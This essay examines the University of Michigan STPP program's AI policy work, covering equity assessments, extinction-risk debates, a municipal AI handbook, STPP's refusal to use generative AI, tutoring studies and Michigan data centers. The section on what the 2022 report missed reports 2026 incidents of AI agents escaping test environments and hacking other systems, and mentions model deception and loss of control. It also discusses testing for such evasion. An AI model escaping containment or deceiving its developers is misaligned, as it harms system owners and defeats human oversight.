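Parthasarathy and Katzman want regulators to assess technologies for their effects on equity before they reach the market, and to prohibit those that disproportionately harm marginalized communities. The assessment would cover a system's data and code, who uses it, and in what setting. Members of the affected communities would take part voluntarily and be paid.

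### Parthasarathy's asteroid

Parthasarathy has come close to addressing extinction directly. In *Parthasarathy comments on one year of ChatGPT* (McAlpine and Wadley, 2023), she warned against treating AI as either "an asteroid coming to destroy us all" or a magic wand. She said that AI is "made by and for humans", so citizens can shape it. She had said "It is us" of ChatGPT earlier that year (Ford School, *Parthasarathy*, 2023).

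Parthasarathy's argument that humans build the technology is a good one against fatalism but a weak one against extinction risk, since people also made nuclear weapons. Building a technology gives people a chance to control it, and those worried about extinction are asking whether people will use that chance in time. Parthasarathy did not say in these remarks how likely she thought a catastrophe was.

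Kleinman does not appear to have commented publicly on existential risk. Her work on civil rights and equity does not indicate her view, since a person can care about those issues and existential risk.

### What the 2022 report missed

None of the twelve recommendations includes a test for whether a model will act against its developers' intentions. The closest is the question of whether an app might produce "false or dangerous results". This omission became serious in 2026. In July, members of the House introduced a bill to let the government shut down risky models. The bill followed what Baeza Garcia (2026) describes in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* as a hack by a rogue OpenAI model. In December, Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

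A model that did this could still have scored well on STPP's criteria if its corpus was diverse and its answers were accurate and fair. Inspecting the corpus would also have helped little, because developers now shape much of a model's behavior after it has learned from the corpus. They do this by rewarding the model for completing tasks, and the corpus does not show what it learned from those rewards.

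In fairness to Okerlund and colleagues, the LLMs of early 2022 mostly wrote text and did not run other people's computers. But the worry about existential risk had been familiar since at least 2014, when Stephen Hawking and several AI researchers raised it in public. STPP's method probably made it easy to miss, because the team looked for older technologies with similar effects, and it is hard to find one that pursued a goal its makers had not given it. The Boeing 737 MAX, whose software pushed the nose down while the pilots fought it, is about the closest example in the report, but the team used it to show how companies deflect blame.

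The 2026 incidents support the extinction argument's step about unintended goals far better than its step about a system that nobody can stop, so they do not prove the argument. Parthasarathy said in March 2025, according to the Ford School, that AI does not "understand" anything. She was arguing against replacing government workers with AI, and understanding matters in that work. But her remark offers little reassurance about the incidents, because the owner of a hacked computer has the same problem whether or not the program understood what it was doing.

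### What extinction forecasts can crowd out

Critics of the existential-risk framing say it draws attention away from people whom AI is hurting now. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie worried that the framing could distract regulators and researchers from mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. They also thought work on those problems would help prevent larger disasters later.

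The FRONTIER Act shows how this can happen. The July 2026 text from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), which Trahan has since revised, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Suppose a medical app repeats the spirometer's race correction, and a hundred Black patients die over several years because they were diagnosed too late. Their deaths would fall outside the definition because no single incident caused them, so the developer could comply with the rules on catastrophic risk without looking for the problem.

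Congress might not have written an equity law even if nobody had mentioned extinction. It had passed no general law on AI and discrimination before 2023 either. Some politicians now treat the subjects together. In October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell presented a framework for "catastrophic risks and other AI harms", described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

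### Shared remedies, different tests

The two camps now ask for several of the same things. In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund signed a letter to the Senate alongside Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Cause. The letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, describes the most advanced systems as posing "plausibly existential risks". The signatories asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. They also mentioned child safety on chatbots as another matter for Congress.

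Public Citizen, a consumer group, had made a similar case from the other side of the debate. Its report on generative AI argued that the government could block unsafe products, make companies test products before release and demand that they build in equity. An essay in TIME argues that the two positions overlap for a practical reason, since outside auditors have already found bias in facial recognition and could catch future failures too.

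An auditor finds only the problems the audit tests for. Testing for racial bias in medical advice requires only matched cases that differ in the patient's race. Testing whether a model will evade its controls requires giving it tools and an opportunity to do so, preferably without revealing that it is a test. A model could pass either test and fail the other. If a law requires "independent testing" without naming both, the regulator will probably use whichever one it knows how to run.

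Transparency is harder to agree on. Okerlund and colleagues wanted corpora to be public and judged models partly on how open their algorithms were. People who fear dangerous models want some of the same material kept secret. In a July summary of the FRONTIER Act, Rep. Trahan's office listed unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, as a critical safety incident, along with loss of control and a model deceiving its developer. Publishing a corpus does not reveal the weights, so the conflict is only partial, but a regulator would have to decide what outsiders may see.

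Some remedies address only one side's concerns. Basic income and community-designed models would do little to stop a system that had escaped its developers' control. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have a federal center track how well AI systems can develop their own successors, but this would not help a patient with a late diagnosis. The SAFE AI Act goes further and would let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Okerlund and colleagues had asked developers to shift effort from building new models to maintaining old ones, because they worried that the old models would fall behind changes in language. Following that advice would also have slowed the race that the signatories of the 2023 letter wanted to pause.

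## Kleinman's advice on generative AI to governments and universities, 2023 to 2026

Most of the 2022 recommendations were for Congress and federal agencies. Much of Kleinman's public work since 2024 has been for people who have no power to license language models but must decide whether to use them, such as a village clerk deciding whether to paste meeting minutes into one.

### A handbook for local officials

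STPP's main publication for local governments is Trevor Odelberg's *Artificial Intelligence Handbook for Local Government*, published in September 2024. People from the Michigan Municipal League, an association of the state's cities and villages, helped with it. Kleinman is one of eight contributors.

Odelberg encourages officials to open a free ChatGPT account and try it on job descriptions, meeting notes and simple translations. They should check every fact, disclose that they used AI and keep confidential information out of their prompts. They should also retype the text instead of pasting it, which makes them more likely to notice mistakes.

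The handbook has four tiers of risk:

| Tier | Examples | What a town should do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Real-time AI surveillance of public spaces; AI-generated images or video | Not use it |
| High | Health, safety, education, transportation, employment, law enforcement | Tell users, have people oversee it, document it, collect feedback and check it periodically |
| Medium | Chatbots | Tell users, take precautions and have people oversee it |
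| Low | Spelling and grammar assistants | Very little |

Officials rate a tool using a ten-part checklist. A city might use it, for example, to rate a chatbot that would answer residents' questions about trash pickup, permits and water bills.

1. Scope: The city could limit the chatbot to its own web pages and have it send anything about a water shutoff to a person.
2. Ethics: A wrong pickup day means a week of smelly trash, but a wrong deadline for contesting a bill could leave someone without water. The city should also check whether the answers are as good in Arabic or Spanish as in English.
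3. Data handling: The web pages may still list last year's fees, and residents will type in their account numbers whether or not anyone asks for them.
4. Legal considerations: Officials have to ask whether the vendor trained the tool on copyrighted material. For any major chatbot the answer is yes, so this doesn't help them choose.
5. Human oversight: Residents need a way to report a bad answer and a phone number that somebody picks up.
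6. Performance: A clerk could grade the chatbot's answers to 200 real questions before launch. If 190 are right and residents ask 2,000 questions a month, the city should expect about 100 wrong answers a month.
7. Documentation: Someone has to log the errors and report them to the vendor.
8. Training: Staff learn what the chatbot tends to get wrong.
9. End of life: The city and the vendor agree on who will delete old conversations when the contract ends.
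10. Final assessment: The city rates the risk as low, medium, high or unacceptable.

The last step is the weak one because Odelberg gives no rule for turning nine sets of answers into a rating. The tiers also mix types of software with subjects, so a chatbot that answers questions about a vaccination clinic is medium risk as a chatbot and high risk as a health application. The city would do better to rate each type of question separately, and let the chatbot answer questions about trash but not about shutoffs. The checklist is still useful because vendors probably won't dwell on steps 6 to 9 in a sales pitch.

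The handbook's cautionary example is MiDAS, software that Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using in 2013 to screen claims for fraud. The software treated small discrepancies as fraud, worked from missing or corrupt data and ran with almost no human oversight. Odelberg reports that 85 percent of the 40,195 cases it flagged by 2015, or about 34,000, were wrong. The state paid $20 million in 2022 to settle a class action, according to the Ann Arbor Observer. The same agency has since launched the state's first AI-powered chatbot, as the State of Michigan's *Michigan's AI and the Workforce Plan* notes.

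### Chatbots first, then last

Kleinman's 2024 slides for municipal officials, *AI For Local Governments & Municipalities*, share the handbook's principles and several of its examples. She listed chatbots first among the successful uses and cited one in Buenos Aires that answers more than 5 million questions a month. That figure measures how much people use the chatbot, not how accurate it is. She also cited a more useful measure from Chattanooga, Tennessee, where an AI traffic project cut delays on its targeted route by 32 percent.

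In the slides, Kleinman also told officials that current AI is not "intelligent", "original" or "self aware". Her claim that it is not original has held up poorly, given the mathematics that Claude produced in 2026. Her closing advice, "Start with policy", is more durable. She wanted towns to adopt flexible rules early so that their staff could experiment safely.

She was more skeptical in July 2025, in her keynote at a state forum on AI and civil rights. According to STPP's *Kleinman gives keynote on AI regulation at Michigan civil rights forum* (2025), she said that governments often use AI as "a technical solution to a social problem", and that when things go wrong, the fault sometimes lies in "the choice to use a technology at all rather than humans."

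MiDAS partly supports her point. More accurate software would have accused fewer innocent people, but someone would still have needed to call claimants to ask about discrepancies, and the state had largely taken people out of that job. Her point applies less to technical problems, such as retiming hundreds of traffic lights as traffic changes, which no clerk could keep doing by hand.

By May 2026 Kleinman had made chatbots her lowest priority for government use of AI. In Michigan Advance's *Artificial intelligence creates a brave new world for state agencies in Michigan* (2026), she said that public-facing systems, which governments often consider first, are the last place she would put AI. She said chatbots often frustrate residents and can damage public trust in the long term. She preferred specialized systems, such as software that works out where a city could fit another bus.

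The handbook lists transportation as high-risk and chatbots as medium-risk, which seems to reverse Kleinman's ranking. Kleinman's ranking makes sense for a planning tool, because a transit agency can check a proposed bus route before any passenger depends on it, while a chatbot gives its wrong answers directly to residents.

### State employees and their own accounts

Kleinman also told Michigan Advance that without a clear policy, state employees are "trying stuff". Anyone can open a free ChatGPT account, so an agency may not know what its staff are doing. She wanted managers to encourage openness and track errors, ideally without punishing anyone for them. She also wanted states to change how they buy software so they can drop a product when its maker merges or goes out of business.

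Kleinman was speaking of state governments in general. Michigan had issued guidelines for its agencies in 2025, and in August 2026 its technology department described a statewide process that "replaces fragmented, agency specific experimentation" (Michigan Department of Technology, Management & Budget, *MI Artificial Intelligence*). The department was describing its own work, and Kleinman's error log would still be useful because an approval process does not show who is using a personal account.

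It would also supply evidence of how well AI projects work, which most states lack. Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Assessment* (2026) found that states had moved quickly on AI rules and pilot projects but more slowly on measuring the results. A bill from Michigan state representative Jaime Greene would set up a pilot program in which a person reviews all output, followed by a public report on time saved and problems found. The bill had reached the House Rules Committee by May.

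Kleinman would rather not leave the problem to agencies and towns. She said governments should regulate the companies so that harmful tools never reach the public. In the same interview, she commented briefly on existential risk, saying that talk of "big future apocalypses" distracts from harms that are already here. That puts her on the equity side of the debate. Her reason was that new technologies have repeatedly hurt people who were already marginalized. This is a good reason to attend to present harms, but it has little bearing on how likely a catastrophe is.

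### Five reasons not to use it

In September 2025 STPP published a one-page policy without a named author, *Why We Do Not Use Generative AI*. STPP does not use generative AI to create text or images for its publications, and it tries not to publish AI-made work by others. It gives five reasons, addressed partly to students:

- Accuracy: The tools are often wrong and change the meaning of texts they summarize. Community groups and legislators rely on STPP's work.
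- Trust: Users can't be sure that their information stays private, and smooth AI prose makes readers doubt the work.
- Costs: The tools consume energy and water, pollute, help scammers and give employers an excuse for layoffs.
- Copyright: Companies trained the models on protected work without asking or paying, and users may plagiarize without knowing it.
- Learning: Students need the practice. Using AI in their work is like using a forklift at the gym.

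A companion page, *Why we do not use generative AI in STPP* (2025), offers a version that other institutions can edit under a Creative Commons license.

The University of Michigan has taken the opposite approach. In 2023 it launched its own chatbot, U-M GPT, along with a tool for building bots from a user's own data. The university tells faculty that U-M GPT is private and free, and that nobody will train models on what they enter. That addresses part of STPP's privacy objection, although stored conversations can still leak. Instructors set their own rules, and the university advises them against using AI detectors.

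In the University of Michigan CRLT's *Results of the Fall 2025 U-M Undergraduate Student GenAI Sentiment Survey*, 70 percent of respondents said the university did little or nothing to prepare them to use AI effectively, and 85 percent wanted moderate to extensive preparation.

Of the five reasons, accuracy has changed the most. One of STPP's sources is a forum thread about ChatGPT miscounting the letter r in "strawberry", a well-known mistake of 2024 models. After the mathematical results of 2026, "frequently wrong" no longer fairly describes the best models on questions with checkable answers.

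AI summaries are harder to judge. STPP also links to a database of court filings with citations that AI had invented. The database shows that professionals miss such errors, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody counts the filings that AI got right. In a fair test, experts would look for mistakes in human and AI summaries of the same research without knowing which was which.

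The human summaries would have errors too. In STPP's data center report, *What Happens When Data Centers Come to Town?* (2025), Terry Nguyen and Ben Green place a proposed project in "Genesee County, Alabama", but the site is in the town of Alabama, in Genesee County, New York.

STPP's claim about readers' trust has some support. Dunn (2026) reports in *U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity* that people question the authenticity of positive AI-written messages more than negative ones. Their distrust evidently depends on the content, and a policy brief is not much like either kind of message.

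The copyright argument is too sweeping. Some publishers have licensed their texts to AI developers, and in June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, though keeping pirated copies was not. Kleinman once advocated fair use for librarians, but could consistently think that a library deserves more latitude than an AI company. The page is also unsigned, so the argument may not be Kleinman's.

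### What experiments show about learning

The forklift comparison is popular, and Dan Cryer, an English professor, also used it in Michigan Public's *College students, professors are making their own AI rules* (2026). Controlled experiments suggest that it fits some uses of AI but not others.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey who were practicing math. One group had only their notes and textbooks. A second also had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third had a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints written with teachers' help and avoided revealing the answer. The chatbot group did 48 percent better than the first group on the practice problems, and the tutor group did 127 percent better. Everyone then took an exam without AI. The chatbot group scored 17 percent worse than the first group,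 while the tutor group scored about the same as the first group.

That is good evidence for STPP's argument about ordinary chatbots. It is also a reason for caution about AI tutors, because a large improvement during practice produced no clear improvement on the exam.

Kestin and colleagues (2025) got a better result in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*. They had 194 Harvard physics students take one lesson with an AI tutor at home and another in a class where they worked through problems together. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and usually in less time. The instructors had given the tutor complete solutions and told it to reveal them one step at a time. But the students took the tests soon after each lesson, so the study does not show how much they remembered later.

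Neither experiment involved writing, which is most of what a policy student does. In STPP's view, "writing is thinking". A student who has a chatbot write her memo is in much the same position as the Turkish students with the ordinary chatbot, but one who asks it to criticize her draft still has to do the thinking. Researchers could test this by asking both kinds of student to write a new memo without AI a few weeks later.

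Some of STPP's colleagues are more hopeful. *It isn't always cheating* (Hindi, 2025), by researchers at the university's School of Information, argues that AI can help students learn if they use it thoughtfully. Kleinman does not appear to have commented publicly on students' use of AI under her own name.

### Advising others on tools STPP won't use

STPP encourages town officials to try ChatGPT but will not use such tools for its own publications. This is partly because a mistake in a policy brief can end up in a law, whereas a weak first draft of a job description does little harm. Officials were also going to use chatbots anyway, so teaching them to be careful makes sense even to someone who wishes they would stop. The two documents agree on images, which Odelberg also advises against generating.

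The objections about electricity use and copyright, by contrast, don't depend on the job. A clerk's prompt uses as much electricity as a researcher's, and the model was trained on the same books. Odelberg raises both problems and still suggests opening an account. If they are good enough reasons for STPP to abstain, STPP should explain why they aren't good enough for a town. It could argue that a short-staffed village gains more from the tools than a university center does, but that argument appears in neither document.

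Abstaining also saves very little energy. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours. At that rate, an office of 20 people sending 50 prompts each per day would use 0.24 kilowatt-hours a day, about as much as a microwave oven uses in 15 minutes. Long agent tasks use far more, and Google's figure excludes training. But STPP's argument about energy use has to be mainly about the industry's total demand, which is the subject of a fight over data centers in Michigan.

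### Data centers in Michigan

Kleinman discussed the environmental effects of data centers in Michigan Advance's *As data centers flock to Michigan communities, what protections exist for residents?* (2025). Some data centers cool their computers with water and return it warm to a river or lake, which can harm the ecosystem even if the water contains no chemicals. Closed-loop systems use less water but tend to use more energy. She also mentioned noise, light and air pollution. She said some sites run diesel generators around the clock, often in communities that already face environmental injustice.

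Kleinman noted that smaller data centers can operate without much disruption. Since the disruption comes partly from the size of the new ones, she asked whether the products they run, such as ChatGPT, are "serving a purpose in society". She did not answer the question but thought the trade-offs made it worth asking.

Nguyen and Green wrote their report with the Michigan Environmental Justice Coalition. They argue that data centers raise electricity bills, create few permanent jobs and keep fossil fuel plants open. A 2024 Michigan law exempts large data centers from sales and use taxes until at least 2050 if they invest $250 million and create 30 well-paid jobs. Nguyen and Green want states with such tax breaks to require energy audits, public reporting and new renewable power, and to repeal the breaks if those requirements fail.

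Their evidence on electricity bills is weak. They report that Michigan's residential rates have risen 25 percent since the company Switch built a data center near Grand Rapids in 2017. US consumer prices rose about 28 percent between 2017 and 2024, so rates did not outpace inflation. A better test would compare similar utilities with and without large data centers.

The Citizens Research Council of Michigan, a nonprofit research group, reached a milder verdict in *Data Centers in Michigan* (June 2026), concluding that the harms are "often overstated". Michigan has plenty of water, and state regulators have ordered utilities to prove that large customers will not raise other people's rates. The council thinks other customers probably paid some of the cost of serving data centers, but that this explains only a fraction of recent rate increases.

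Noise is the harm that worries the council most. People who live near large data centers describe a low drone, day and night, that they feel as much as hear. The drone often stays within noise limits that local governments wrote for other sounds, so the council wants much stricter limits.

The council's board chair works for Consumers Energy and another member for DTE Energy, according to the full report. Both utilities stand to sell power to data centers. That does not make the analysis wrong, but its reassurance about rates deserves more scrutiny than its warning about noise. The council also agrees with Nguyen and Green that data centers create few permanent jobs, a conclusion unwelcome to the industry's supporters.

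The council says data centers have brought new gas plants mostly to states without renewable energy mandates like Michigan's. But Virginia has had such a mandate since 2020, and Nguyen and Green report that data centers there have prolonged the use of coal and led to new gas proposals.

The council calls AI's wider effects "entirely irrelevant" to where a data center might go, which conflicts with Kleinman's question about ChatGPT. The council is right about a township zoning board, which has no good way to judge the value of a chatbot. But the legislature gave the industry a tax break, so it can reasonably ask what the public gets in return.

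### The forecast of environmental injustice

In 2022, Okerlund and colleagues forecast a rush for cheap land, which has since come. The advocacy group For Love of Water (2026) counted at least ten proposals for very large data centers in Michigan's Lower Peninsula, and regulators approved the state's first in December 2025.

But the team expected the rush to displace poor and minority residents. In *Data Center Challenge in Michigan*, energy consultant Douglas Jester explains that the large sites available are mostly farmland. One of the fiercest disputes is in Howell Township, in Livingston County, which is among the state's wealthier and whitest counties. Local officials have also often sided with protesters instead of treating them as criminals. About 50 Michigan communities have temporarily limited data centers, according to Michigan Public's *As data centers expand in Michigan, so do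 environmental and economic concerns* (2026).

Memphis, Tennessee, fits the forecast better. Elon Musk's company xAI powered a data center there with gas turbines near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighborhood that already had heavy industry. But residents complained mainly about air pollution rather than the loss of homes that the forecast described.

In Michigan, the burden could still fall hardest on poorer households, because electricity bills take a larger share of their income. That depends on how much data centers raise rates, and Nguyen and Green disagree with the council about this. Better evidence on air pollution is also needed. Kleinman said that some data centers run diesel generators around the clock, while the council says they rarely use backup power. Operators could settle this for each site by publishing the hours their generators run.
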